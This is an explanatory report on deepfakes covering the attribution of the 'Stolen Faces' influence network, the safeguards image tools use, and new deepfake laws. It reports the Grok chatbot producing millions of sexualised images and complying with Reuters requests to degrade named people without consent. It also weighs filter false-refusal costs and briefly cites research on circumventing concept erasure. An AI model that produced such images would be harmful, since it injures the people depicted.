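Finding the operator doesn't reveal the sponsor. A person who runs fake accounts may be a government employee, a contractor, a volunteer or somebody who earns money from views. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), James Pamment and Victoria Smith divide the evidence for answering this question into three kinds:

- Technical evidence includes internet addresses, domain registrations, device settings and payment details.
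- Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, such as when they post and which methods they repeat.
- Contextual evidence concerns what the material says, what was happening at the time and whose interests it serves.

Technical evidence can be very specific, but operators can rent servers abroad or buy accounts with misleading details. Behavioural evidence is good for linking accounts, though it may not reveal who pays for them. In the STOIC network, for example, DFRLab found invented faces that appeared on only two or three accounts. Because Midjourney makes four pictures at a time, it suspected there were more accounts to find.

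Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to find and to overrate. A fake that damages Ukraine's reputation may serve Russia's interests, but a sincere opponent of Ukraine or someone posting for clicks could also have made it. Contextual evidence is most useful when it agrees with independent technical and behavioural evidence.

Pamment and Smith also distinguish evidence by who can see it. Anybody can check public posts, but only a platform has login records, and only a government has secret intelligence. A company or government may therefore name a sponsor for excellent reasons that outsiders can't verify. Readers then have to consider its past record and whether it benefits from the accusation.

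Careful investigators say how far their evidence goes. Graphika's Fulde-Hardy judged that the people behind one operation were "very likely located in China", based on technical details of its websites and accounts. That judgment doesn't identify a sponsor. Meta went further with Spamouflage. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the company said it had connected separate clusters of accounts and attributed the operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". This links the people to an institution but doesn't establish who gave the orders.

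The STOIC case is unusual because investigators completed almost the whole chain of attribution. Researchers found the network from public posts, Meta and OpenAI named the firm behind it, and journalists reported that an Israeli ministry had paid for the network. Each step needed information that the previous investigators probably didn't have, so a researcher who named the ministry at the start would have been right only by guessing.

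A false accusation against a government can damage relations between countries, and a false claim of foreign sponsorship can discredit people who were expressing their own opinions. Naming a sponsor should therefore require stronger evidence than calling a group of accounts fake, and a platform can remove fake accounts without knowing who paid for them.

### The "Stolen Faces" network

*Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) documents a network for which only some of the five questions have answers. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, at least 293 accounts on TikTok and Instagram posted 3,201 political videos, mostly about Canada. The videos had 22.1 million views. Most used footage of real influencers with AI voices and redrawn lips, and none disclosed the use of AI.

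The evidence that the videos are fake is strong because Bridgman and colleagues found originals. In June, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven posted the same footage with a voice talking about Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. The researchers compared the pixels in the two versions on a scale where 1 means identical. Her hair scored 0.90 and her eyes 0.84, but her mouth only 0.61. Raven had taken 21 seconds of the original and looped them forwards and backwards for 200 seconds.

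Another account used one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six videos with different scripts. In one he seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. His head and shoulders moved identically in all six, which a real speaker could not do.

TikTok labeled as AI-generated only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage. A detector that looks for wholly synthetic pictures may well miss a redrawn mouth, and TikTok couldn't rely on the posters to disclose it. Some viewers did better because they knew the person. Serapio (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* that followers of Cole Bennett, a Canadian political commentator, sent him videos that used his face with somebody else's words.

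Comparing the videos with the originals shows which parts are fake, but it doesn't show which software was used or which accounts requested the voices and lip movements. The 293 known accounts posted the videos, but the operators may have made the videos with separate accounts or on their own computers.

Bridgman and colleagues linked the accounts mainly by their behaviour. The accounts shared formats, titles, captions and even typing errors. Independent creators may copy a successful format, but shared mistakes and a shared method of altering stolen footage make coordination much more likely.

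The evidence about location is weaker. Posting and registration times didn't fit North American time zones, and activity fell when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. The researchers conclude that whoever ran the network was almost certainly outside North America, and they treat the Chinese settings and registrations as the only clue to which country.

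That caution seems right. Posting times are consistent with a whole region, and software can post on a schedule. Language settings and registrations may belong to whoever created the accounts, who can be in a different country from the person using them, as the Bangladeshi seller shows. The clues make a North American hobbyist unlikely, but they fit a Chinese state campaign, a commercial network in Southeast Asia and several other possibilities.

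Nobody has established the network's purpose either. Stories about the trade war between Canada and the United States accounted for 71% of views, and the most-viewed story, with 5.1 million views, was an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump. Such stories would suit a government that wanted to divide the two countries, but making viewers angry also helps somebody who wants attention. The contradictory scripts for Jikh fit that motive at least as well as they fit a consistent political aim.

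Bridgman and colleagues found no visible way for the network to make money, unlike a network of 340 Facebook pages that the same research centre exposed in June. This counts somewhat against engagement farming, but the accounts were new, and their owners could have planned to earn money later or sell them. The network grew from three active accounts to 157 in three months, and a business could have invested in that growth as easily as a state.

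The network's TikTok accounts had about 30,500 followers registered in Canada and the United States, or roughly 120 per account, but its TikTok videos had about 18 million views. Most of those views probably came from TikTok's recommendations rather than from followers, so the operators didn't need a government's resources to find an audience.

TikTok and Instagram could answer more of these questions than outside researchers can, because they may have login addresses, device details and contact information that would connect the accounts to particular people. On 13 November, the day after *Stolen Faces* appeared, TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network (CTV News, *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods*, 2026). This stops the videos from gaining more views on TikTok but also removes public evidence, so further attribution depends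 on what data TikTok kept and who it is willing to share it with.

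## Safeguards built into the tools

A company that runs a hosted image tool can act before a fake is made, by refusing the request, while investigators can trace a fake only afterward. These companies usually combine several controls because each one uses different information.

| Control | Information it uses | What that information can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Pictures and captions collected before any request | Whose photographs users will upload |
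| Prompt check | The user's words, sometimes with the earlier conversation | Whether the words are true |
| Upload check | The photograph | Whether the person in it agreed |
| Output check | The finished picture, sometimes beside the upload | What the user will do with it |
| Likeness limit | A list of protected people or a record of permission | Who an unlisted person is |
| Account monitoring | Past requests, refusals and complaints | What the same person does elsewhere |

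### From the training data to the finished picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version in which he wears a bikini.

A developer may remove sexual pictures from a model's training data. That makes explicit output less likely, but it probably won't stop the tool from putting someone in a bikini, since a model must be able to draw swimwear to draw people at a beach. Filtering can also distort the data. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, the word "woman" became 14% rarer in the captions and "man" only 6% rarer. The company corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight.

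In a chat service, a language model reads the request before any image model runs, and may refuse it. The company steers the language model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes Virginia's allegation that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is under age. Such instructions reduce mistaken refusals, since people call adult women girls, but they also lead the model to give users the benefit of the doubt where a mistake does the most harm.

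A company can also run a classifier, separate software that scores the prompt for signs of abuse. Both the chat model and the classifier have good grounds to refuse if the user admits that the colleague never agreed, but neither can check a user's claim that he did.

Software can compare an uploaded photograph with fingerprints of known child abuse images and estimate whether the person in it looks under 18. The comparison reliably identifies known images but cannot detect new ones. Age estimates are least accurate for people close to 18, so a company that wants to protect 17-year-olds has to refuse some edits to photographs of 20-year-olds.

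An output check can catch nudity that nobody asked for, or that the user requested in words the prompt check missed. If the software examines only the finished picture, an edited picture of a colleague in a bikini may look like an ordinary holiday photograph. Comparing it with the upload can reveal that the edit removed the colleague's clothes.

OpenAI described three successive safeguards when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The chat model could refuse the request, one set of classifiers could block the prompt, and another could block the finished picture.

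### What a filter costs

Suppose users make 10 million edits a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive edits misses 500. If it also blocks 1% of the other 9,990,000, it blocks 99,900 legitimate edits, which make up more than 90% of all the edits it blocks.

The company can make the filter stricter, or add a slower, more careful check of everything the filter flags. The table assumes this second check keeps 95% of the abusive edits blocked and releases 90% of the legitimate ones.

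| Setting | Abusive edits missed | Legitimate edits blocked | Legitimate edits blocked per abusive edit blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 500 | 99,900 | 10.5 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 100 | 499,500 | 50.5 |
| First setting plus a second check | 975 | 9,990 | 1.1 |

The stricter filter stops 400 more abusive edits but blocks 399,600 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each additional abusive edit it stops. The second check greatly reduces mistaken refusals but nearly doubles the number of abusive edits that get through. It also costs money and delays the user.

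These figures treat every edit separately, but abusers can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Account monitoring is useful because repeated refusals are much stronger evidence of abuse than a single refusal. At a 1% error rate, a person who makes 100 legitimate edits has a 63% chance of at least one refusal but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. An abuser who makes ten attempts will almost certainly be refused at least five times. In practice, errors are not spread evenly. A painter who works from nude models may be wrongly refused every day, so a person should probably review an account before the company closes it. An abuser whose account is closed can also open another.

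### Published rules on real people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, so an obvious caricature of a president needs no permission under this rule. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 forbids impersonating someone in order to deceive, and lets Google make exceptions for art, education and documentary work.

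SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) now sets the rules for Grok, since xAI has become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Midjourney, the image service that DFRLab suspected was used to make portraits in the STOIC network, had stricter rules about celebrities than the others in its 2025 community guidelines.

| Provider | Public figures | Private people | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The general rule against confusing uses of a likeness | The same rule, plus a ban on non-consensual intimate content | Bans sexual material, including AI-made |
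| Google | The general rule against deceptive impersonation, with possible exceptions | The same rule, plus a ban on non-consensual intimate images | Bans material related to child sexual abuse |
| SpaceXSI | No separate rule | Bans undressing, sexual alteration, deceptive impersonation and portrayal "in a false light" | Bans sexualising or exploiting children |
| Midjourney | Bans "offensive or inflammatory" images of them | Bans sexual images of anyone | Bans sexualising minors |

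The providers largely agree about sexual images of real people and about children, and differ mainly on how much mockery of public figures they allow. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it let users depict adult public figures and let those figures opt out. An opt-out list does little for private people, because the company would have to recognise faces it has no reason to know.

A published rule is poor evidence of what a tool will do. SpaceXSI's ban on showing someone in a false light, taken literally, could cover much political satire, which would make it one of the strictest rules in the table. An earlier version of the policy, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, already banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children. The ban on pornographic likenesses arguably did not cover images of people in bikinis, and the current policy closes that gap by explicitly banning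 "undressing or nudifying real persons".

### Asking the person shown

OpenAI's video app Sora had a feature, first called "cameo" and later "Characters", that let people give permission in advance for others to use their likeness. They recorded their face and voice in the app, chose who could use the likeness, and could withdraw permission later. The recording made it harder to enrol somebody else from a stolen photograph.

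Sora later also accepted ordinary photographs of friends and family. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users had to attest that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI restricted these videos more than those made with Characters, and restricted them further if anyone in the photograph looked young. An attestation makes careless users think about consent and gives the company grounds to close an account, but someone willing to humiliate a classmate will presumably also lie about consent.

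People who have died can't record themselves or consent to being depicted. In October 2025, at the request of Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, OpenAI stopped Sora users from depicting him after some had made disrespectful videos of him.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in April 2026, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the planned closing date for the API. Neither that article nor Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) suggests that the consent system failed, but it ran for less than seven months, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often people got around it.

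### Grok

Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit. Anyone on X could request a picture by addressing the chatbot's account in a reply, and the account posted the result publicly in the same thread. A harasser could therefore create an image and publish it with a single request, to an audience that often included the woman in the photograph.

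Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Some of the women were celebrities, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X.

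#### How many images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI software, it counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the result, which was 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. The CCDH applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images:

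12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

It also found 101 sexualised images of likely children in the sample, which scales up to more than 23,000.

If the sample was random, chance would shift the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, so chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image is a much larger source of doubt. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the definition includes swimwear and that the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so even Musk's own bikini picture would count. The number of non-consensual images is therefore lower than 3 million by an unknown amount.

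Two other analyses give similar results for women. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers about 20,000 images, mostly from the week before the peak. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the images.

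AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the CCDH's share for children. The figures are compatible because the 2% includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary pictures.

#### What the company changed

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted in early January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its owner thought, and Social Media Today reports that Musk at first defended users' right to make any lawful image.

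By 9 January, the company was letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's X account. This sharply reduced the number of images. In theory it also made abusers easier to identify, but the deepfake specialist Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would stop users from generating pictures of people in bikinis or underwear where that was illegal, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

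The January limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Pictures made with the app or website may never appear on X, so none of the counts includes them.

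#### Tests after the changes

In a test described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect an improvement, but with so few requests it could also be chance.

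One reporter told Grok that a male colleague was shy and would hate to see himself in a bikini, and that the picture was for sharing around the office as a joke. Grok made the picture, and kept making similar ones after the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child. In 17 of the 45 requests that Grok fulfilled in the first round, the reporters had said the images would be used to degrade someone.

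An image tool usually can't tell whether someone consented, but that is a weak excuse for these results because the prompts included that information. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, so existing safeguards can block them. Reuters did not ask for full nudity, and its test did not measure how many harmless edits those three tools refuse.

In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of prominent women still hosted on Grok's site, some of them photorealistic. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that the women included the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. The safeguards therefore still failed sometimes, but people outside the company can't tell how often because they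 don't know how many requests Grok refused.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to Gizmodo (2026). The subsidiary is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In November, responding to lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon, it said it takes action against offending accounts and notifies the police, Rankin reports. It blamed the misuse on "bad actors" and said it had responded quickly with stronger safeguards. The term "bad actors" fits people who deliberately bypass a safeguard better than it fits users in the first days of January, when a plain request in a public reply often worked.

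A group of US attorneys general also asked the company to let people decide whether Grok may edit what they post, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Such a setting would have stopped the simplest form of the abuse, in which someone replied to a woman's photograph and asked Grok to edit it, but it would not have helped once someone saved the photograph and uploaded it again.

### Models that anyone can download

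Prompt checks and account monitoring don't apply to an open-weight model that someone runs at home, so its safeguards have to be built into the model's parameters or applied by the platforms that distribute it.

#### Filtering the data

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering most sexual pictures out of its training data. Users complained that the model drew people badly. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company relaxed it for version 2.1 two weeks later. Anyone who disliked the filtering could keep using an earlier version, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

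Filters also miss some abusive images. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image models. Removing such images is necessary but not enough, because a model trained on images of children and of adult nudity may be able to combine the two. The child-safety organisation Thorn therefore recommends that developers keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual material in training data.

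#### Removing what a model has learned

Developers can also try to remove a concept from a finished model without training it again from the beginning. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It reverses the guidance formula that many diffusion systems use to follow a prompt. For the unwanted word, the developer retrains the model to make this noise estimate:

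new estimate = plain estimate − η × (text estimate − plain estimate)

The term in brackets is how much the word changes the original model's estimate, and η sets how strongly the developer pushes the other way. If the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the word and 0.5 with it, and η is 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After enough retraining, the word steers the picture away from the concept instead of towards it.

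Concept erasure changes the model's own parameters, so users can't simply switch it off like a separate filter. But it mostly changes how the model responds to particular words, and other inputs may still produce the concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* (2023), Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods and recovered erased concepts from all of them without altering the models' parameters. Users can also restore a concept with an adapter. Erasure can damage related abilities too. For example, a model that avoids nudity may become worse at drawing skin or swimmers.

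A developer can remove a celebrity's name from an image model but cannot do the same for a private person, such as a user's classmate, whom the model was never trained to depict. The user supplies that person's face later, through a photograph or an adapter (a small add-on trained on pictures of the person). Restricting the model's ability to produce sexual content is therefore a more useful way to protect private victims of sexual deepfakes, since every such image depends on it.

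#### Rules at the hosting sites

Sites that host models and adapters can refuse to distribute some of them. Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found nearly all of the deepfake variants they counted, long allowed adapters of real people but forbade using them to make sexual images. It could not see whether people followed that rule at home. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned adapters of real people. The new rule is much easier to enforce, because a moderator needs to judge only whom the adapter depicts, but it also removes adapters that people used for harmless fan art.

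In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have made most of these models harder to get. However, private groups may hold many more, and people can still train new ones at home. Hosting rules probably work best against people who would use a ready-made model but wouldn't train their own.

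### How strict the defaults should be

Supporters of strict defaults point out that many abusers are not determined. Nudifying apps existed well before December 2025, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days once the tool was free, public and usable by replying to a post. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Some of the new users were surely joining in a joke, and some may have switched from other apps, but it is hard to believe that millions of these images would have been made with other tools.

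Opponents reply that strict defaults most hurt people with legitimate uses, since a committed abuser can download a model without such restrictions. A satirist needs a president's recognisable face, a painter may need a nude, and a newspaper may want to show readers how a known fake was made. Companies also tend to refuse whatever might embarrass them. In 2023 Midjourney blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping. Its founder, David Holz, said the company wanted to "minimize drama". The block applied to users everywhere, including in countries where mocking Xi is legal.

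In the filtering example, the benefit depends heavily on displacement, the share of blocked abusers who get the same image elsewhere. The first filter blocks 10.5 legitimate edits for every abusive one. If half of the blocked abusers succeed with another tool, it blocks 21 legitimate edits for each abusive image it prevents. That still seems justified to spare someone a sexual fake, since most of the 21 people can reword a request or use another program. The stricter filter would block 999 more legitimate edits for each additional abusive one, or about 2,000 for each additional image prevented if displacement is the same, and at that ratio the opponents have a strong case.

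How strict the default should be also depends on the kind of edit. Few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in an uploaded photograph, so a strict default there suppresses little satire or journalism. But a realistic picture of a politician at an invented event can be a joke or a fraud, depending on its caption. For such pictures, a watermark and a label seem a better default than refusal, with firmer limits on invented confessions or voting instructions.

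An image company could exempt some users from a strict default after checking who they are. A swimwear shop, for example, could show signed agreements with its models and then edit their clothing freely. This would suit established businesses better than unknown artists, who may have no contracts to show and may not want to share their passports with the company.

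## What the law asks of makers, tool companies and platforms

Companies that make image tools used to decide for themselves which safeguards to build. Since 2025, governments have required some of those safeguards and placed further duties on people who make deepfakes and platforms that carry them.

| Who bears the duty | Rule | Main requirement | Applies since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
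| Makers | US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Not to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made | May 2025 | Two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor |
| Tool companies | EU AI Act, Article 50 | To mark generated media so that software can detect it | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Tool companies | EU AI Act, nudification ban | Not to supply tools that make intimate images without consent | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
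| Platforms | US Take It Down Act, removal part | To remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 | More than $50,000 per violation |
| Very large platforms | EU Digital Services Act | To assess and reduce the risks their services create | August 2023 | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Makers

#### Sexual images

The Take It Down Act made it a US federal crime to publish a non-consensual intimate image. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was meant to. An AI-made image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Making an image without showing it to anyone is not a crime under the act.

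England and Wales went further in February 2026, when it became an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This covers someone who posts a photograph of a clothed person on a message board and asks for a nude version. Police will rarely learn of an image that its maker never shares, so the offence probably matters most for requests and for images that police find while investigating something else.

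EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise producing a sexual deepfake and then making it public, if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. This EU minimum does not cover an image that stays private, but countries may pass broader laws.

These laws also differ in what they count as intimate. The Take It Down Act covers images of bare genitals, bare female nipples and sexual acts, among other things, so most of the "put a bikini on her" pictures fall outside it. English law also counts pictures of people in their underwear, so it comes much closer to covering what Grok's users were asking for.

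Courts have begun to impose large penalties on individuals. In September 2025, Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women. Rotondo had been living in the Philippines and told Australia's online safety regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. The regulator brought its case after he travelled to Australia.

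#### Fraud and elections

Fraud law needs no special rule for deepfakes because it punishes lying to get money, whatever tools the fraudster uses. In the United States, wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison. Police who can trace payments would therefore deter voice-cloning fraudsters more than a new law would.

Election rules are more varied. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, not for the fake voice. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

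Wisconsin requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use synthetic media, and Derrick Van Orden's videos of his opponent reportedly lacked one. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which a congressional campaign can easily afford.

Stricter election laws face free-speech challenges under the US Constitution. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws that the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris had challenged. One restricted people who distributed deceptive election deepfakes, and the judge found that it violated free speech. The other required large platforms to block such material, which conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

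### Tool companies

#### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets different duties for providers, who supply AI tools, and deployers, who use them.

Providers must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the marks need only be as reliable as is "technically feasible", and providers may take cost into account. Providers whose tools were on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

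The marking duty has exceptions for tools that assist with standard editing, tools that do not substantially change the user's material or its meaning, and some police work. Brightening a photograph clearly counts as standard editing, but removing a witness does not, because it changes the photograph's meaning. A tool that blurs one face by redrawing the whole picture, as may have happened with Ro Khanna's family photograph, is harder to classify.

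Deployers must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. If the work is obviously satirical, artistic or fictional, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil it. A newspaper doesn't have to label AI-written text if an editor takes responsibility for it, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this exception as narrow. There is no equivalent exception for deepfake pictures.

The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a deployer. A political consultant must label a deepfake, but a student who makes one of a classmate doesn't have to and is subject only to criminal and civil law. Someone who earns money from engagement with their posts probably counts as a professional user, but anyone posting anonymously from abroad can ignore the rule with little risk.

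#### The code of practice

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). For images, the code combines signed metadata, such as a Content Credential, with an invisible watermark, as OpenAI had begun to do in May.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with Article 50, but can choose another method. The duty also applies to developers of open-weight models, although people who run those models at home may find ways to avoid a watermark.

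#### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Making such images is the intended purpose of the system.
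- Such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people report.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

The condition about safeguards matters most for general-purpose tools. If a user tricked ChatGPT into making such an image once, that would not necessarily make ChatGPT illegal, because OpenAI could point to its filters and to how it responded. A tool that undresses people whenever a user asks would probably be banned. An open-weight model that needs an adapter before it can make such images may fall outside the ban, since its developer could argue that adding the adapter is a significant modification.

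The ban does not clearly cover bikini pictures, because the text refers to "intimate parts" and a swimsuit covers most of them. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). If the final guidelines leave this point open, companies and courts will have to settle it.

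Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine depends on a company's size. It is the higher of €35 million or 7% of turnover for a large company, and the lower of the two for a small or medium-sized one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million, while a nudify app with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. A fine of that size is a fairly weak deterrent for a profitable app, but an order to stop operating in the EU would hurt it more.

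### Platforms

#### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that host users' posts to let people report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

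The victim doesn't have to identify the maker or prove which tool made the picture, which helps greatly when nobody can trace it. But she must know that the image exists and where it is. If classmates are passing it from phone to phone, there may be no public post to report.

Removal under the law is also slow compared with how fast an image tool can produce pictures. At its average rate in early January 2026, Grok's account would have posted almost a million more images in the 48 hours after a first removal request, though many of its pictures were not intimate in the legal sense. There seem to be no published figures yet on how often platforms meet the deadline.

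Civil liberties groups object that people can misuse the process to remove lawful material. Platforms have good reason to remove doubtful images without much checking, because they risk a penalty for wrongly keeping an image up, and the act protects good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be legal. A right of appeal for the person who posted the image would reduce this problem without delaying removal.

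#### Reducing systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts more responsibility on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must look for "systemic" risks from their services, including the spread of illegal material and harm to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The act lists marking deepfakes prominently as one possible step.

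A platform can therefore break the DSA even if it removes every image that somebody reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These include investment advertisements in which AI-made versions of public figures claim to have made money. The Commission estimates that millions of scam advertisements drew billions of impressions in the EU, but it doesn't say how many used deepfakes.

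The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are. This seems more promising than asking Meta to recognise every fake face, since scam advertisements fell sharply after Taiwan introduced a similar requirement. Meta can still reply before the Commission reaches a final decision.

The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, the first penalty under the DSA. Part of the case concerned X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive because they could expose users to scams. X has asked an EU court to cancel the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. By then it had accepted X's proposals for correcting the violations, according to *L'UE accepte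 des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026).

### China and India

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate realistic images must usually add a visible label and a hidden one, stored in the file's metadata, that identifies the provider. Users must declare AI-made material when they post it, and nobody may remove or forge a label.

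The rules also require platforms to check pictures for hidden labels. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the picture is AI-made. If only the user says so, it must tell them that the picture may be AI-made, and if it finds other traces of generation, that the picture is suspected to be. The AI Act puts no such general duty on platforms, so in Europe a picture can still carry its mark when it reaches a social network, yet viewers may never see a label.

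A Chinese user can ask for a picture without a visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, and a government could use that record to trace a satirist.

India's February 2026 rules require labels on realistic synthetic media and give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. The shorter deadline can limit the spread of a sexual image, but it also leaves a platform almost no time to object when an official wants to suppress criticism.

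### How the rules apply to Grok

Grok made millions of sexualised images around the start of 2026, most of them before the main rules for companies took effect. Officials have therefore relied largely on older laws.

#### Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary SpaceXSI on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while knowingly leaving out necessary safeguards.

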